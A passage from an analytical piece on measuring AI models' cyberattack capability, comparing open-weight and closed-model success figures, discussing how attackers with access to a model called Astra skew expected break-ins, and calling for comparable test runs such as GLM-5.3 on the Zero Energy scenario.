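The open-weight figure of 5% is close to this average, and the closed figure of 90% is far too high. But the one attacker with Astra accounts for more than a quarter of the expected break-ins, and an analyst using only the open-weight column would miss this. Nobody knows the real share of attackers with such access, so the analyst would have to try several values for it.

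One objection is that two verdicts let readers pick the one that suits them. A software company could quote the open-weight column to avoid spending on security, and a security firm could quote the closed column to sell its products. Selective quoting would be harder, though still possible, if each column showed who has access, whether safeguards were on and when open-weight models are likely to catch up.

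Two columns also need tests that allow a fair comparison, and the table above has few of them. The Irregular scenarios were not identical. The ExploitBench scores come from different testers, and jyn notes that OpenAI and Z.ai disagree on the exact figures. The most informative addition would be a run of GLM-5.3 on Zero Energy with the same starting access, time and budget as Astra. AISI expects to test frontier models from other developers, but has not said whether these will include open-weight models.
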